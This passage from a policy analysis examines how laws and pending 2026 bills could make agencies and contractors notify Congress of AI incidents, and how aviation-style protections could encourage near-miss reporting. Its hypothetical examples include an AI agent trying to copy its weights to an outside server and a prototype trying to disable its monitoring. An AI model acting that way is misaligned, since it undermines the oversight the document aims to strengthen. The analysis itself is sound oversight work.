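The "reasonable basis" test seems the best of these for AI, although people will argue about when a reasonable basis existed. Someone could claim that NSA had one in May 2006, because at least nine people may have known what was on the list, but NSA would answer that none of them knew it was wrong. A drafter who prefers a formal determination can set a deadline for it, as the Energy Department does by allowing two hours to categorize an event. The law should also require notice if the deadline passes without a decision, because otherwise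 the official can still delay the notice by doing nothing.

### Leaders only or whole committees

The President may limit notice of a new covert action to the Gang of Eight only in extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests. This exception covers planned decisions. The same section of the U.S. Code requires agencies to keep the full intelligence committees informed of covert actions, including significant failures.

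The argument for telling only leaders is strongest while a weakness is unfixed. If one prompt makes a military model ignore its limits, anyone who learns the prompt can use it until the program fixes the model. An official may also speak sooner and more frankly to eight people than to two committees and their staff.

But leaders alone can do little with what they hear, because they have less time and fewer specialists than a committee and can't hold a hearing or question engineers without involving other people. By mid-April 2009, the committees had received several private briefings on the NSA problem that AP described, and the Senate intelligence committee was planning a closed hearing.

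A reasonable compromise is to let the agency tell only the leaders for a short fixed period, perhaps 14 days, after which the notice automatically goes to the whole committee. To extend that period, the agency would have to ask the leaders and give a reason. Without an automatic end, agencies could routinely use an exception meant for emergencies to report embarrassing news.

The drafter also has to choose how many committees to notify. The information security law names five, plus the relevant authorizing and appropriations committees. *Keeping Congress Informed* (2004), an NSA employee newsletter, described notices to the intelligence and appropriations committees and any other committee with jurisdiction. Including the appropriations committees makes sense because they can withhold money until a program fixes a fault. If the list is long, each committee may assume another is following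 up, so the law should name one that is required to do so.

### Written or oral notice

An agency can give oral notice within hours and answer questions on the spot. Officials may also say things they would hesitate to put in a document others will read for years. But a listener may misunderstand or forget technical details, and the agency can later claim to have said more than it did.

The NSA case shows the value of written notice, because a legislature can't tell whether an agency met its deadline without a record of when the agency reported. The House committee's notice has a date, though an index entry mislabels it, but the evidence for when the judiciary committees learned is one official's anonymous remark to a reporter.

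The law can require both written and spoken notice. NSA's *Notification and Update*, a memo that became public in 2013, shows that the agency told committee staff directors about further matters orally on June 25, 2009, and then confirmed them in writing. The Hanford law puts written notice first. In an older copy of the U.S. Code, *Notification regarding air release of radioactive or hazardous material* requires the Energy Department to follow that notice with a briefing within seven business days of learning about the release. If an AI system is still running outside its limits, a telephone call followed by a short written notice would be sensible. In less urgent cases, the written notice should come first so that staff can prepare questions for the briefing.

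### A fixed deadline or "promptly"

A general duty, such as keeping a committee "fully and currently informed," covers events nobody foresaw, and an agency can't satisfy it by waiting until the last permitted day. It also lets the agency take longer over a hard case without breaking the law. But it sets no deadline, so the House intelligence committee could not have called NSA's notice late, even though it waited 41 days longer than the court did.

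A fixed deadline makes late notice easy to identify, even for a junior aide. But it can also become the normal delay, since an office with 30 days will often use all of them. The usual solution is to combine a fixed deadline with a flexible one, for example by requiring notice "as soon as possible and no later than seven days" after discovery. The fixed deadline matters most when relations between the agency and the committee are poor, which is also when "as soon as possible" is hardest to enforce.

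The deadline must leave time for any steps the law requires before notice is sent. The Secretary of Energy may send notice of a security failure only after consulting the Director of National Intelligence and the FBI, as appropriate. Consultation can protect an ongoing investigation, but it also means two more offices could delay the notice. The law limits this delay by keeping the 30-day deadline in place during the consultation. An AI law with a seven-day deadline should do the same and let the agency send the first notice if another office has not answered in time.

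### One notice or several

The two security laws call for only one notice, which saves the agency paperwork and spares the committee repeated minor revisions. One notice may be enough for a lost document whose contents everyone knows, but if staff don't yet understand an event, the legislature receives only the earliest and least reliable account of it.

The alert list was one of several problems at NSA. The agency's director ordered an end-to-end review of how it handled the telephone records, and on February 26, 2009, the day after the notice to the House committee, the government reported further matters to the court in a *Notification of Compliance Incident* (2009). In April, NSA's *Congressional Notification* (2009) to the Senate intelligence committee added a matter that the agency had only recently identified. A May memo to the House committee, also titled *Congressional Notification*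 (2009), gave the status of the review and cited a commitment to "the earliest possible notification of potential issues". Without later notices like these, a committee would not have heard about anything the review found after February.

The information security law requires the agency to send updates within a reasonable time after it learns more about an incident. Each update must summarize the threats, weaknesses and effects, whether the system complied with requirements at the time, how the agency detected and responded to the incident, and any risk assessments it had made beforehand. An AI law should also require those earlier risk assessments, so that the committee can compare what happened with the program's written baseline.

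"A reasonable time" has the same weakness as "promptly", and the law sets no date for a final report. A drafter could require the agency to send an update every 30 days until it files a final report, even if nothing has changed. This would be tedious for minor events, so it should apply only to the upper severity categories.

### The agency's judgment or someone else's

Letting the agency decide which events it must report has advantages. Its staff know the system and the secrets around it, and they can tell a dangerous fault from a harmless one faster than an outsider can. This arrangement also gives the legislature a named official to hold responsible. Under the Defense Department's law, that official is the Secretary, who decides whether a notice is due based on the likely harm.

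The agency also has the most to lose from a notice. If the Secretary considers harm unlikely, the committees receive no notice and so have nothing to challenge. The abnormal occurrence law reduces this conflict of interest because the Commission usually judges events at facilities that other organizations run. A court can also review the Commission's determination. That protection would be weak for a secret AI program because hardly anyone would know enough to sue.

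A law can also limit the agency's discretion by having someone else write the definition, as the budget office does for major information security incidents. Federal agencies must also have an independent evaluation of their information security every year, usually by their inspector general, that includes tests on a sample of systems. The evaluation may expose an agency that regularly decides its incidents are minor, though Congress won't learn of an incident from it within seven days.

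The alert list is a reason to give outsiders a part in the decision. Lawyers from another department recognized the problem within a day of hearing how the list worked, after insiders had missed it for more than two years. But the court's rule was already in writing, so the lawyers only had to compare it with what NSA told them. Outsiders looking at a strange result from an AI model may have no such rule and will depend on the program's staff to tell them whether the result is surprising.

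An AI law could therefore let either the agency or its inspector general decide that an event is reportable, with the first decision starting the deadline. If the agency disagreed, it could send its own view along with the notice but could no longer stop it. The inspector general would need access to the program's internal reports, or it would know only what the agency chose to share.

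## Telling the legislature about AI incidents under current rules and pending bills

Federal agencies must already tell Congress about some AI incidents, but mostly under laws written for other problems, such as stolen secrets and hacked computers. Four bills introduced in 2026 would create duties specific to AI. Under three of them, Congress would learn of the most serious incidents within about ten days. The fourth, the House defense bill, has advanced the furthest. The version its drafters published in May would give Congress only a yearly count.

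### What agencies must report now

The annual defense acts contain most of the requirements to tell Congress about military AI. Basumallik and colleagues compiled the major AI provisions of the fiscal year 2026 act. They describe several reports and briefings to Congress, but none that an AI incident would trigger.

Section 1533 of that act sets up the team that assesses the Department of Defense's AI models, and its briefings follow the team's progress. The team has until January 2028 to finish assessing the Department's major systems. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the Department use it each year and it isn't used solely for research or testing. As the commentary points out, some of the most powerful systems may have only a few users, so the assessments could miss the programs where unexpected behavior would matter most.

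Officials' decisions trigger the reporting duties attached to Directive 3000.09, the Department's policy on autonomous weapons. Besides the waiver notices and annual reports already mentioned, the Department must brief the defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive. Suppose the Deputy Secretary waives the directive's review for a new interceptor drone, and the drone later attacks a friendly vehicle. The committees would learn of the waiver within 30 days, but none of these duties would require the Department to tell them about the attack.

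The briefings on changes could still be useful, because a committee could use them to ask what the Department does when an autonomous weapon behaves unexpectedly. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, known as NSPM-11, ordered the Secretary of Defense to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Each change should lead to a briefing.

The executive branch also has its own AI rules, including the Office of Management and Budget's memoranda on agencies' use of AI and an October 2024 framework for national security systems. A drafter should check the current versions for internal reports that a statute could require agencies to send to Congress. But a President can rewrite these rules without Congress, so a committee that wants dependable notice needs a statute even if a current rule provides for it.

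For now, notice depends mostly on whether an AI event fits one of the general laws on unplanned events.

| Event | Law most likely to apply | Why notice might not come |
|---|---|---|
| A spy copies the weights of a classified military model | Defense security failures, 30 days | The deadline starts only when the Department determines that it happened, and the Secretary must consider significant harm likely |
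| A spy copies a model's weights at a nuclear weapons laboratory | Atomic energy defense security failures, 30 days | The Secretary of Energy has the same discretion |
| The depot agent reads several hundred personnel files | Information security, 7 days | The agency must judge it a "major incident", and several hundred files may be too few |
| An intelligence agency's model invents a source, and analysts act on it | Intelligence failures, no fixed deadline | The law doesn't define a significant failure |
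| The translation model explains how to exploit a software flaw | None | Nobody stole, leaked or damaged anything |

The gap is widest when a model does something its makers didn't expect, because existing laws cover theft but may not cover that behavior.

### How long Congress could wait under each bill

S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, is newer than the House defense bill (H.R. 8800) and the two bills already discussed, S. 4656 on military AI and H.R. 9477 on private developers. Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced it on September 29, 2026. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), it would give the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers 72 hours to report anything that presents an acute national security risk. The Secretary of Defense would then have seven days to inform the two Armed Services Committees.

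The table gives the longest delay each bill would allow between discovery and notice to Congress, assuming that the 72 hours in S. 5601 run from discovery.

| Bill and type of event | Report to the government | Notice to Congress | Longest lawful delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 4656: theft of weights, foreign intrusion, supply chain compromise or tampering | 72 hours | 7 more days | 10 days |
| S. 4656: serious vulnerability or concerning behavior | 7 days | 7 more days | 14 days |
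| S. 4656: event the Department discovers itself | Not needed | 7 days | 7 days |
| S. 5601: acute national security risk | 72 hours | 7 more days | 10 days |
| S. 5601: other material security incidents | Up to 90 days | None described | No limit |
| H.R. 9477: imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm | 7 days, or sooner if the Commerce Department requires it | 48 more hours | 9 days |
| H.R. 9477: other reportable activity | 7 days | 30 more days, on the likely intended reading | 37 days |
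| H.R. 8800, section 1501 | "Prompt" | Once a year, 2027 to 2031 | Nearly two years, or longer if the internal report is slow |

The figure for H.R. 8800 is high because the House Armed Services Committee's May print requires a report each year but sets no date within the year. If the Department sent one report in early January 2028, it could wait until December 31, 2029, to report an incident discovered the next day. The duty ends after the 2031 report.

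Suppose all four bills have become law in these forms. At 9 a.m. on Wednesday, March 1, 2028, a large contractor discovers that an AI agent it runs for the Department has tried to copy its weights to an outside server. Under S. 4656, the contractor must report the attempt by 9 a.m. on Saturday, March 4, and the committees must hear about it by March 11. The deadlines are the same under S. 5601 if the attempt counts as an acute risk. H.R. 9477 gives the contractor until March 8 to report, and the Commerce Department until March 10 if the agent could try again. If the danger has passed, Commerce probably has until April 7. Under section 1501, if the 2028 report went out in February, Congress might not learn of the attempt for another 22 months, and then only as part of a total.

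These delays are in addition to the time before each duty takes effect. S. 4656 allows 90 days to add the reporting clause to existing contracts. S. 5601 gives the Secretary 180 days to write regulations, and H.R. 9477 gives the Commerce Department 180 days to decide which models and developers it covers. A serious incident in the first few months after enactment could therefore go unreported without anyone breaking the law.

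The bills also do little about late notices to Congress. H.R. 9477 allows a civil penalty of up to $2 million for each day of a continuing violation, so a developer that reports ten days late could owe $20 million, but the Secretary of Commerce would not be fined for informing Congress late. The incident section of S. 4656 has no penalties, although the Department could use ordinary contract remedies against a contractor that breaks the reporting clause.

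### Errors in the deadlines

Two of these deadlines may not work as their drafters intended, because each contains what looks like a wrong cross-reference.

In the U.S. Senate text of S. 4656, the Secretary's seven-day period starts when the Department receives "an initial report under subsection (b)". But subsection (b) covers the guidance the Secretary must write for contractors, while the deadlines for contractors' reports are in subsection (c). Read literally, the text may mean that a contractor's report never starts the seven-day period.

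The mistake probably wouldn't remove the duty to report, because the seven days also start when the Department discovers an incident, and officials who have read a contractor's report have presumably discovered it. But if the Department wanted more time, it could argue that an unconfirmed report isn't a discovery, and that the seven days begin only when its own investigators agree with the contractor. The deadline would then have the same weakness as deadlines in the laws that count from a formal determination. A court might correct such an obvious error, but a dispute over a late notice to a committee is unlikely to reach a court. Changing the letter before the bill passes would be much easier.

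It's also unclear whose receipt of a report starts the notification period. Contractors would send their first reports to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, but the Secretary has to notify Congress. If a report took five days to pass between the two offices, the Department might claim five extra days. A drafter could prevent this by starting the period when any Department official receives the report.

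The error in H.R. 9477 could matter more. The U.S. House text posted by the bill's sponsor requires the Commerce Department to inform Congress within 48 hours of a report that presents an imminent or ongoing risk, and within 30 days of "any report submitted under paragraph (2)". Paragraph (2) of that subsection covers only supplemental reports, the updates developers send as they learn more. The drafters may have meant paragraph (2) of the previous subsection, which lists all reportable activity.

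Suppose a developer finds that its model can help design a biological weapon, fixes the problem the same day and reports it to the Commerce Department. The 48-hour rule doesn't apply because the risk is over. Read literally, the 30-day rule doesn't apply either unless the developer later sends an update. Congress might never learn that the model had this ability. The drafters could prevent this by requiring notice to Congress of every initial report within 30 days.

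### Classified information in S. 4656

Under a separate rule in S. 4656, nothing in the incident section requires disclosure "in a manner inconsistent with the protection of classified information" or of other information protected by law. On a narrow reading, this rule governs only how the Department sends a notice, so the Department could send a classified notice through secure channels to the Armed Services Committees, which already handle such material.

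A department that wanted to disclose less could read the rule as permission to leave information out. "Other information protected by law" might include a contractor's trade secrets, which could cover most of the important details about how a model failed. The bill also preserves "any applicable privilege", so the Department might withhold a lawyer's analysis of the incident. Every notice would still have to include a summary, but a sentence as vague as "an AI system used for logistics behaved unexpectedly" might meet that requirement.

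The narrow reading seems more natural, because the rule refers to how disclosure happens, not whether it happens. Still, a statute shouldn't leave the point open. The existing laws on defense and atomic energy security failures include a sentence that bars officials from using this excuse to withhold information from the Armed Services Committees, and S. 4656 could copy it.

### Models the government builds

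S. 4656 and section 1501 of H.R. 8800 would both cover models that the Department of Defense builds for itself, while S. 5601 and H.R. 9477 are for companies. Section 1501 applies to AI systems within the Department, from development to operation, whoever made them. S. 4656 covers the Department's own models less directly, by requiring that Congress be notified of any covered incident the Department discovers. The text of that requirement is not limited to contractors, but the section's heading mentions only them, so a reluctant official might argue that the Department's own work is excluded.

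The contractor duties in S. 4656 apply only to companies that supply a "frontier" model, and a model is frontier only if the Secretary designates it. The definition sets no deadline for designating models. If the Secretary designated none, no contractor would have these duties, and Congress would hear only of incidents the Department discovered itself.

S. 5601 instead sets dollar thresholds, which leave the Secretary less discretion. To be covered, a company must have or be seeking defense contracts worth at least $100 million in total for AI systems or services that use them. It must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years, counting affiliated companies, or use a model from a company that did. These tests would cover the biggest developers and the large firms that build on their models. But they would not cover a small company with a $40 million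 contract for targeting software, even if its software could do more damage than a chatbot with a million users.

A drafter who copies this threshold should state whether it refers to a contract's ceiling or to the amount the government spends. In 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth "up to" $200 million each with four AI companies. Such a contract could meet the threshold as soon as it is signed if the ceiling counts, but might never meet it if only spending counts.

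H.R. 9477 applies to any "person or entity" that develops or trains a model the Commerce Department designates. A contractor that trains a model at a government laboratory might count as an entity, but the bill's fines, subpoenas and trade secret protections suggest that its drafters meant it for companies rather than federal departments.

The other three bills concern only the Department of Defense, so a model that the Department of Homeland Security trained and ran itself, or one that the CIA built for its own analysts, would almost certainly fall outside all four. A legislature that wants notice from government AI programs generally would need to define the reporting duty by what a program does rather than by which department runs it.

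### What Congress would learn, and who would learn it

The notices also differ in how much information they would give Congress. S. 4656 lists six items for the notice to cover, including the model affected, the suspected cause and the steps taken in response. Under H.R. 9477, developers must file detailed reports, but the Commerce Department need only "inform" certain members of Congress, a requirement that a short phone call might satisfy.

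Section 1501 requires the Department to disclose the number of reports, how it categorized them, the main trends and corrective actions, and any recommendations for new policy. It doesn't have to describe any single event. The Department would sort events by whether they need a response across the whole Department, within a program or at one site. A committee might read that there were 2 Department-wide incidents, 31 program-level ones and 190 local ones that year, without learning what happened in either of the Department-wide incidents. The report would be unclassified, with a classified annex if necessary, so members outside the defense committees could read the totals.

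The program behind those totals is stronger than the report. For an event that needs a Department-wide response, section 1501 requires a written plan to correct the problem. Officials must confirm that any safeguards in the plan are in place before the system can remain in operational use. Under the print, none of this goes to Congress, but the plan would make a good follow-up to an incident notice because it would exist anyway and would give a committee something to check later.

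H.R. 9477 has an odd list of recipients. The Commerce Department would inform ten people:

- the Speaker and the minority leader of the House;
- the chairs of the House committees on science, energy and commerce, and intelligence;
- the majority and minority leaders of the Senate;
- the chairs of the Senate committees on commerce, energy and intelligence.

Eight of these ten belong to the majority party in their chamber, and the list omits the committees' senior minority members. By contrast, even the most restricted covert action notices go to equal numbers from each party, because they include the senior minority member of each intelligence committee. If the majority would rather not embarrass the administration, the only others with official notice would be the two minority leaders, who have little time to follow up on a technical report.

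The Armed Services Committees are missing too, so they would have to hear from someone else if a model the military used misbehaved. S. 4656 and S. 5601 have the opposite problem, since their notices would go only to the Armed Services Committees. The National Security Agency is part of the Defense Department but also answers to the intelligence committees, so an incident there should be reported to both the Armed Services and intelligence committees.

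### Would reporting make companies share less?

In *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD* (2026), the law firm Wiley objects to section 1501 because contractors may become more hesitant to share unfinished AI models if the government reports broadly on the models' weaknesses. The firm adds that a reporting program, particularly one that protects whistleblowers, could affect how fast the Department adopts AI.

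This worry is reasonable, though the firm says only that "one can imagine" it, not that it has happened. Unfinished models usually have many faults, and a company that lends one to a military laboratory for early testing might not want each fault recorded in a government database, especially if the company will compete for a contract a year later. If companies hold back prototypes as a result, the Department will learn about faults later than it otherwise would, which would defeat the program's purpose.

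The sponsors haven't answered this point directly. In a 2026 release from her office, *Rep. Sara Jacobs Introduces Bipartisan Legislation to Address AI Weaknesses and Failures*, Representative Jacobs argues that AI failures at the Pentagon "can be deadly" and could even draw the United States into a war. She wants the Department to catch faults before they become catastrophes. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a cosponsor who also wrote H.R. 9477, adds that the military must understand the faults of the systems it uses in battle. Both argue that the benefits are large, but neither shows that companies will keep sharing.

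The bills include protections for companies that report. Section 1501 calls for non-punitive reporting and protection of proprietary information, and its annual report wouldn't have to name any company. H.R. 9477 would generally bar governments from using a developer's reports to regulate or penalize that developer, except to enforce the reporting rules or respond to a danger. Rep. Nathaniel Moran's office also says companies could file a first report in good faith and complete it later.

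Withholding a model from the Department would also help a company less under S. 4656 than under section 1501, because the Senate bill's contract clause covers incidents involving any model that a covered contractor develops, whether or not the Department has received it. The bill even gives companies a reason to disclose concerning behavior to the Department, because behavior they have already disclosed isn't a covered incident. A company could avoid the clause by declining all defense work, but large developers would still face H.R. 9477 if Congress passed it.

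The objection is therefore strongest where sharing is voluntary and the duty still applies once the model is in the Department. A drafter could meet it by lightening the duty for borrowed prototypes for a fixed period, for example by requiring only a quarterly count of ordinary faults. That exception should not cover dangerous behavior. If a borrowed prototype tries to disable its monitoring, the laboratory needs to warn others just as much as it would with a finished product.

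### The defense bill negotiations

The annual defense bill seems the most likely way for any of this to become law soon. The Armed Services Committee approved the bill, H.R. 8800, by 44 votes to 12 on June 4, according to MeriTalk, and the House passed it on July 22. Rep. Sara Jacobs's office confirms that the House version includes the incident reporting program and says the program covers risks from "human-machine teaming", a phrase that doesn't appear in section 1501 of the May print. The wording may have changed before the bill reached the floor, so the print is worth checking against the House-passed version.

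The Senate committee approved its own version by 18 votes to 9 and reported it on June 15 as S. 4784, according to Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's office says this version would require reports of attempts to steal or compromise AI models. If that description is complete, the requirement would not cover dangerous behavior by the models themselves, which S. 4656 covers and current law mostly doesn't. Negotiators from the two chambers have to agree on one text, which both chambers must then pass. In November, the negotiators were still exchanging proposed wording.

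The other three bills have moved less. S. 4656 and S. 5601 went to the Senate Armed Services Committee. The U.S. House of Representatives sent H.R. 9477 to its Energy and Commerce Committee on June 25, and in July the bill was still there, with no cosponsors on record. Moran calls it an early-warning mechanism, according to PYMNTS. Parts of any of these bills could still be included in the defense act, and the Senate committee's version of the act already includes parts of S. 4656.

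The House and Senate provisions would work better together than separately. The House program covers many kinds of event but tells Congress about them slowly. The Senate provision calls for notice of particular incidents but covers fewer kinds. Negotiators could combine them by keeping the House program and adding one sentence:

> Not later than 7 days after any official of the Department receives a report of a covered AI incident that requires, or may require, a Department-wide response, the Secretary shall notify the Committees on Armed Services of the Senate and the House of Representatives.

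The words "or may require" are meant to keep the Department from delaying a notice by leaving an event uncategorized. Counting from receipt by any official avoids the uncertainty in S. 4656 about whose receipt starts the seven days. The sentence still wouldn't cover a model that unexpectedly became much better at something dangerous, because section 1501 doesn't count that as an incident. To cover it, negotiators would also have to borrow the clause on concerning behavior from S. 4656.

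## Getting staff and contractors to report near-misses

A near-miss reaches the legislature only if someone who knows about it decides to report it. Other people can see the damage from an accident, but the only evidence of a near-miss may be a log entry and the memory of the person who was there and may have caused it.

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance on the approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, descended too early and hit a mountaintop. Everyone aboard died. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. If two government programs use the same AI model, one could easily have a near-miss that the other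 never hears about.

### Reasons to stay silent

Suppose an AI agent at a repair depot prepares a command that would delete the parts records for a squadron of aircraft. A contractor's technician sees the command and cancels it just before it runs. The technician had given the agent the wrong permissions that morning, and nobody else noticed.

Reporting the near-miss would mean admitting the mistake, and the technician's employer could lose a performance fee or the next contract. If the records are classified, the technician may not know who is cleared to hear about them and may worry that telling the wrong person would itself break the rules.

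The program office may not want the report either, because it could delay the program. Section 1501 of the House defense bill would keep a system out of use after the most serious events until any planned safeguards were in place. Another section of the same House Armed Services Committee print would set a goal of putting new AI systems on the Department's shared platforms within 30 days of public release, with yearly progress reports to Congress. If Congress judges the office on speed, the office has little reason to encourage near-miss reports.

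The technician may also be better off staying silent. Suppose the mistake carries a 30-day suspension without pay, and there is a 5 percent chance that anyone else will discover it. Staying silent costs the technician an average of 1.5 days' pay, while reporting costs 30. Some people will report anyway out of duty, but a legislature shouldn't design a system that depends on them.

### How aviation made reporting safer

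The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses and disciplines pilots, started a voluntary reporting program in 1975. It soon concluded that the program would work better if someone else received the reports. NASA, which cannot punish pilots, has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976.

Anyone can file a report. The form includes a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. Two analysts screen each report within five working days, and an analyst may call the reporter with questions. NASA then returns the strip as proof of filing and keeps no copy. It removes identifying details from the report and destroys the original, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. If the report describes a hazard, NASA can alert whoever is able to fix it, without giving names.

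The reporter gets two kinds of protection. The FAA may not use the report, or information derived from it, to punish anyone. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a license if the reporter meets four conditions in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021):

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
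- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or evidence that the person lacks the necessary qualifications or competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation in an enforcement action in the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known of it.

Neither protection covers everything. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board and the FAA, with the names still attached. The word "inadvertent" is also open to dispute. According to the law firm Shackelford, the Board upheld a ruling against a license holder whose conduct was not deliberate but was not inadvertent either. An AI technician who skips a required check could be judged the same way, so a statute should say whether people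 who are careless lose the protection.

On these terms, the technician at the depot would do better to report, because filing the form takes perhaps an hour and staying silent still costs 1.5 days' pay on average.

The system received an average of 11,000 reports a month in 2025, according to the aviation news outlet AIN (2025). NASA says it now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, although it counted 8,846 in February 2026. That month it issued 36 alerts, or about one for every 246 reports. An AI program that copies this system will need analysts who can find the few reports that require action.

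### Does protection increase reporting?

NASA's figures are the most detailed evidence, but they come from a single series with no comparison group. Reports rose from about 400 a month in the program's first days to 8,841 a month in 2023. Over the same period, air traffic grew, online filing became available, and organizations began sending copies of reports from their own internal programs. People who file reports have had confidentiality and protection from punishment since the start, so those protections can't explain the growth by themselves.

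A better test would compare reporting before and after NASA took over from the FAA, but NASA's totals begin in April 1976, so they don't include the FAA's first year.

Pilots sent 69 percent of the reports in February 2026. The waiver may be one reason, since a pilot can lose their livelihood if the FAA suspends their license. But pilots also see most of what goes wrong in flight, so they might file the most reports even without a waiver.

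The number of reports depends heavily on how much flying there is. It fell 39 percent, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, and recovered to 106,087 by 2023. The number of AI near-misses reported will probably rise as the government uses more AI, so a committee should ask for near-misses per thousand hours of AI use instead of the raw count.

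ACSF (2026), a safety group for charter and business aviation, claims that crews disclose more, including their own errors, when reports are not connected to enforcement, but it offers no comparison with a punitive system. According to AIN, when reports to ACSF's program fell in 2025, the group suggested several explanations, including seasonal effects and better compliance, but warned that employees might have participated less.

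The evidence shows that people will file millions of reports under a protected system, but not how many they would have filed without protection.

In an AI program, the government could test whether a protected channel leads staff and contractors to report more near-misses by opening it at some sites six months before others and comparing the number of reports per hour of use.

### Two investigations of the same event

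The armed forces face a related problem after a crash, when the best witnesses may be the people at fault, so they run two separate investigations. According to the U.S. Air Force weapons safety manual, the sole purpose of a safety investigation is to prevent another mishap. A legal or administrative investigation serves every other purpose, including discipline.

A safety investigator may promise a witness confidentiality. The U.S. Marine Corps' *USMC Ground Mishap Investigation Course* explains that the promise covers only what the witness tells the investigator, so the same words spoken to a supervisor are not protected. Investigators may make this promise for aviation and friendly fire mishaps and for mishaps involving "complex systems", which presumably include many AI systems. Because these categories cover mishaps, an AI statute should state that investigators can make the same promise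 after a near-miss.

The military can use protected statements and the safety investigators' own analysis only to prevent mishaps. It can't use them for discipline or release them to the public, according to Kirtland Air Force Base. In the other investigation, according to the U.S. Air Force's *AFI91-206(I)* (2004), witnesses may have to testify under oath and may bring a lawyer, and investigators can generally use witnesses' statements against them.

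Physical evidence has less protection than testimony. A statute published by govinfo requires the military services, under certain conditions, to release on request unclassified tapes, scientific reports and other facts from an aircraft accident investigation, even before the final report. The Mobility Forum's *The DoD Safety Privilege* says that courts have protected investigators' analysis but not the factual findings of mechanics who helped them. An AI statute could likewise treat logs, permission settings and test results as facts that both investigations may use.

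Witnesses may not need this protection to be candid. According to a U.S. Air Force pamphlet, the National Transportation Safety Board can subpoena witnesses, and relevant parts of their statements become public. But the Board usually knows about an accident before it questions anyone, whereas if nobody reports a near-miss, investigators won't know to subpoena anyone.

Secrecy can also keep lessons from the people who need them. After a rise in ground mishaps, the Air Force decided to let maintenance crews see the full findings of safety investigations if they first took special training and signed nondisclosure agreements, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

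### What legislators may not learn

Suppose six technicians at different depots each report that an AI agent had permissions it shouldn't have had. Confidentiality helped persuade them to report, but it also keeps a legislative committee from learning that the same manager approved all six sets of permissions after staff had objected. The committee learns only that there were six permission errors, so it asks for better training and can't assign responsibility.

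The committee might not be able to recover that fact later. In the aviation system, NASA would no longer have the names. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Investigations and Reports* (2021) bars commanders from using a safety report to decide whether to open a legal investigation, so if a protected statement is the only evidence of a near-miss, the investigation that assigns responsibility may never begin.

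A statute can reduce this conflict by protecting the reporter while letting most of the other information out:

| Information | Who receives it | Does it identify the reporter? |
|---|---|---|
| Original report | An independent body that collects reports | Only until staff finish their follow-up questions |
| Logs, permissions and test results | Both sets of investigators, and the committees on request | Not as the reporter |
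| Counts, causes and links between reports | The committees, every quarter | No |
| Serious cases | The committees, by the normal deadline for incident notices | No |
| Evidence of a crime or deliberate concealment | The inspector general or the Justice Department | Yes |

In the example of the six depots, the independent body could link the reports and tell the committee that one official had approved all six sets of permissions, without saying who reported them. The committee could then ask the Department for the approval records, which exist whether or not anyone filed a report.

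Severity alone should not remove a reporter's protection. The aviation system can exclude accidents from protection because a pilot generally knows whether there has been one. An analyst who finds a strange entry in an AI agent's log may not know whether it reflects a near-miss or a serious breach, and will hesitate to report it if they could be punished for a breach. Concealment, such as deleting a log, is a better reason to remove protection because people know whether they have done it.

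Removing names also protects reporters less in a small program. In a classified program with 12 staff, the date and the task may be enough to identify the reporter, whereas one pilot is hard to pick out among thousands of reports a month. The independent body could combine reports from several programs before publishing the causes of near-misses, though it would still have to pass on warnings of urgent hazards immediately.

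Investigators should also not promise confidentiality automatically. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's rule, *Promise of confidentiality* in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires each promise to be explicit and in writing, and allows one only where a witness's cooperation depends on it. That rule suits interviews after an event is known, but a channel for voluntary reports needs to offer protection in advance, or people won't use it.

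### The protected disclosure clause in section 1501

Section 1501 would require the Secretary of Defense to set up a protected reporting channel for service members, civilian employees, contractors and subcontractors at any tier. The May print would bar the Department from punishing or retaliating against a good-faith reporter "on the basis of that report alone". The law firm Wiley warns that this may protect contractors less than they hope.

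The wording reasonably stops people from escaping discipline for serious misconduct by reporting it first, but it also lets the Department use the report as a lead. At the repair depot, an official could read the technician's report, pull the agent's logs, find the wrong permissions and suspend the technician based on the logs. If reporting raises the chance of a 30-day suspension from 5 percent to 60 percent, the technician's expected loss rises from 1.5 days' pay to 18.

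The word "alone" is also a problem when an official has more than one motive. If a manager resents a report and the person who filed it also missed a deadline, the Department can argue that the report was not the only basis for a poor performance review.

The clause restrains only "the Department", so it does not cover retaliation by a private employer. The contractor could fire the technician, or a large contractor could drop a small subcontractor that reported a fault. Other whistleblower laws might help in some cases, but section 1501 itself does not protect these people. It also does not designate an office to hear complaints or assign the burden of proving why a punishment occurred.

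It is also unclear whether the clause protects people who are required to report. One subsection requires "prompt reporting" of every covered incident, including near-misses, but the protection is in another subsection and applies to reports made through the protected channel. An employee who sends a required report through the usual chain of command might therefore have less protection than a colleague who volunteers the same information through the protected channel.

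The print does direct the Secretary to draw on established safety reporting programs and to emphasize non-punitive reporting. The Secretary could use that instruction to adopt stronger protections. The Department already has a model in its self-reporting programs for aircrews, which the Department of Defense's *DoDI 6055.19* (2017) governs. But a later Secretary could withdraw any protection that isn't in the statute.

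The Secretary would design the protected channel and choose the official who receives its reports. That official would also coordinate retesting and deployment restrictions. Reports made through the channel would not go to Congress, and the defense committees would get only the annual report. Someone who reported a near-miss directly to a committee would be outside the channel and would have to rely on other laws for protection.

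Negotiators could fix much of this by barring the Department and its contractors from using a report, or evidence derived from it, to punish the reporter, except in cases of crime, deliberate violation or concealment. They could extend the same protection to required reports and to disclosures to the Armed Services Committees through secure channels. The ban on derived evidence would sometimes let a careless person avoid punishment, but without the report the Department might never have learned of the mistake.

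## Finding events that were never reported

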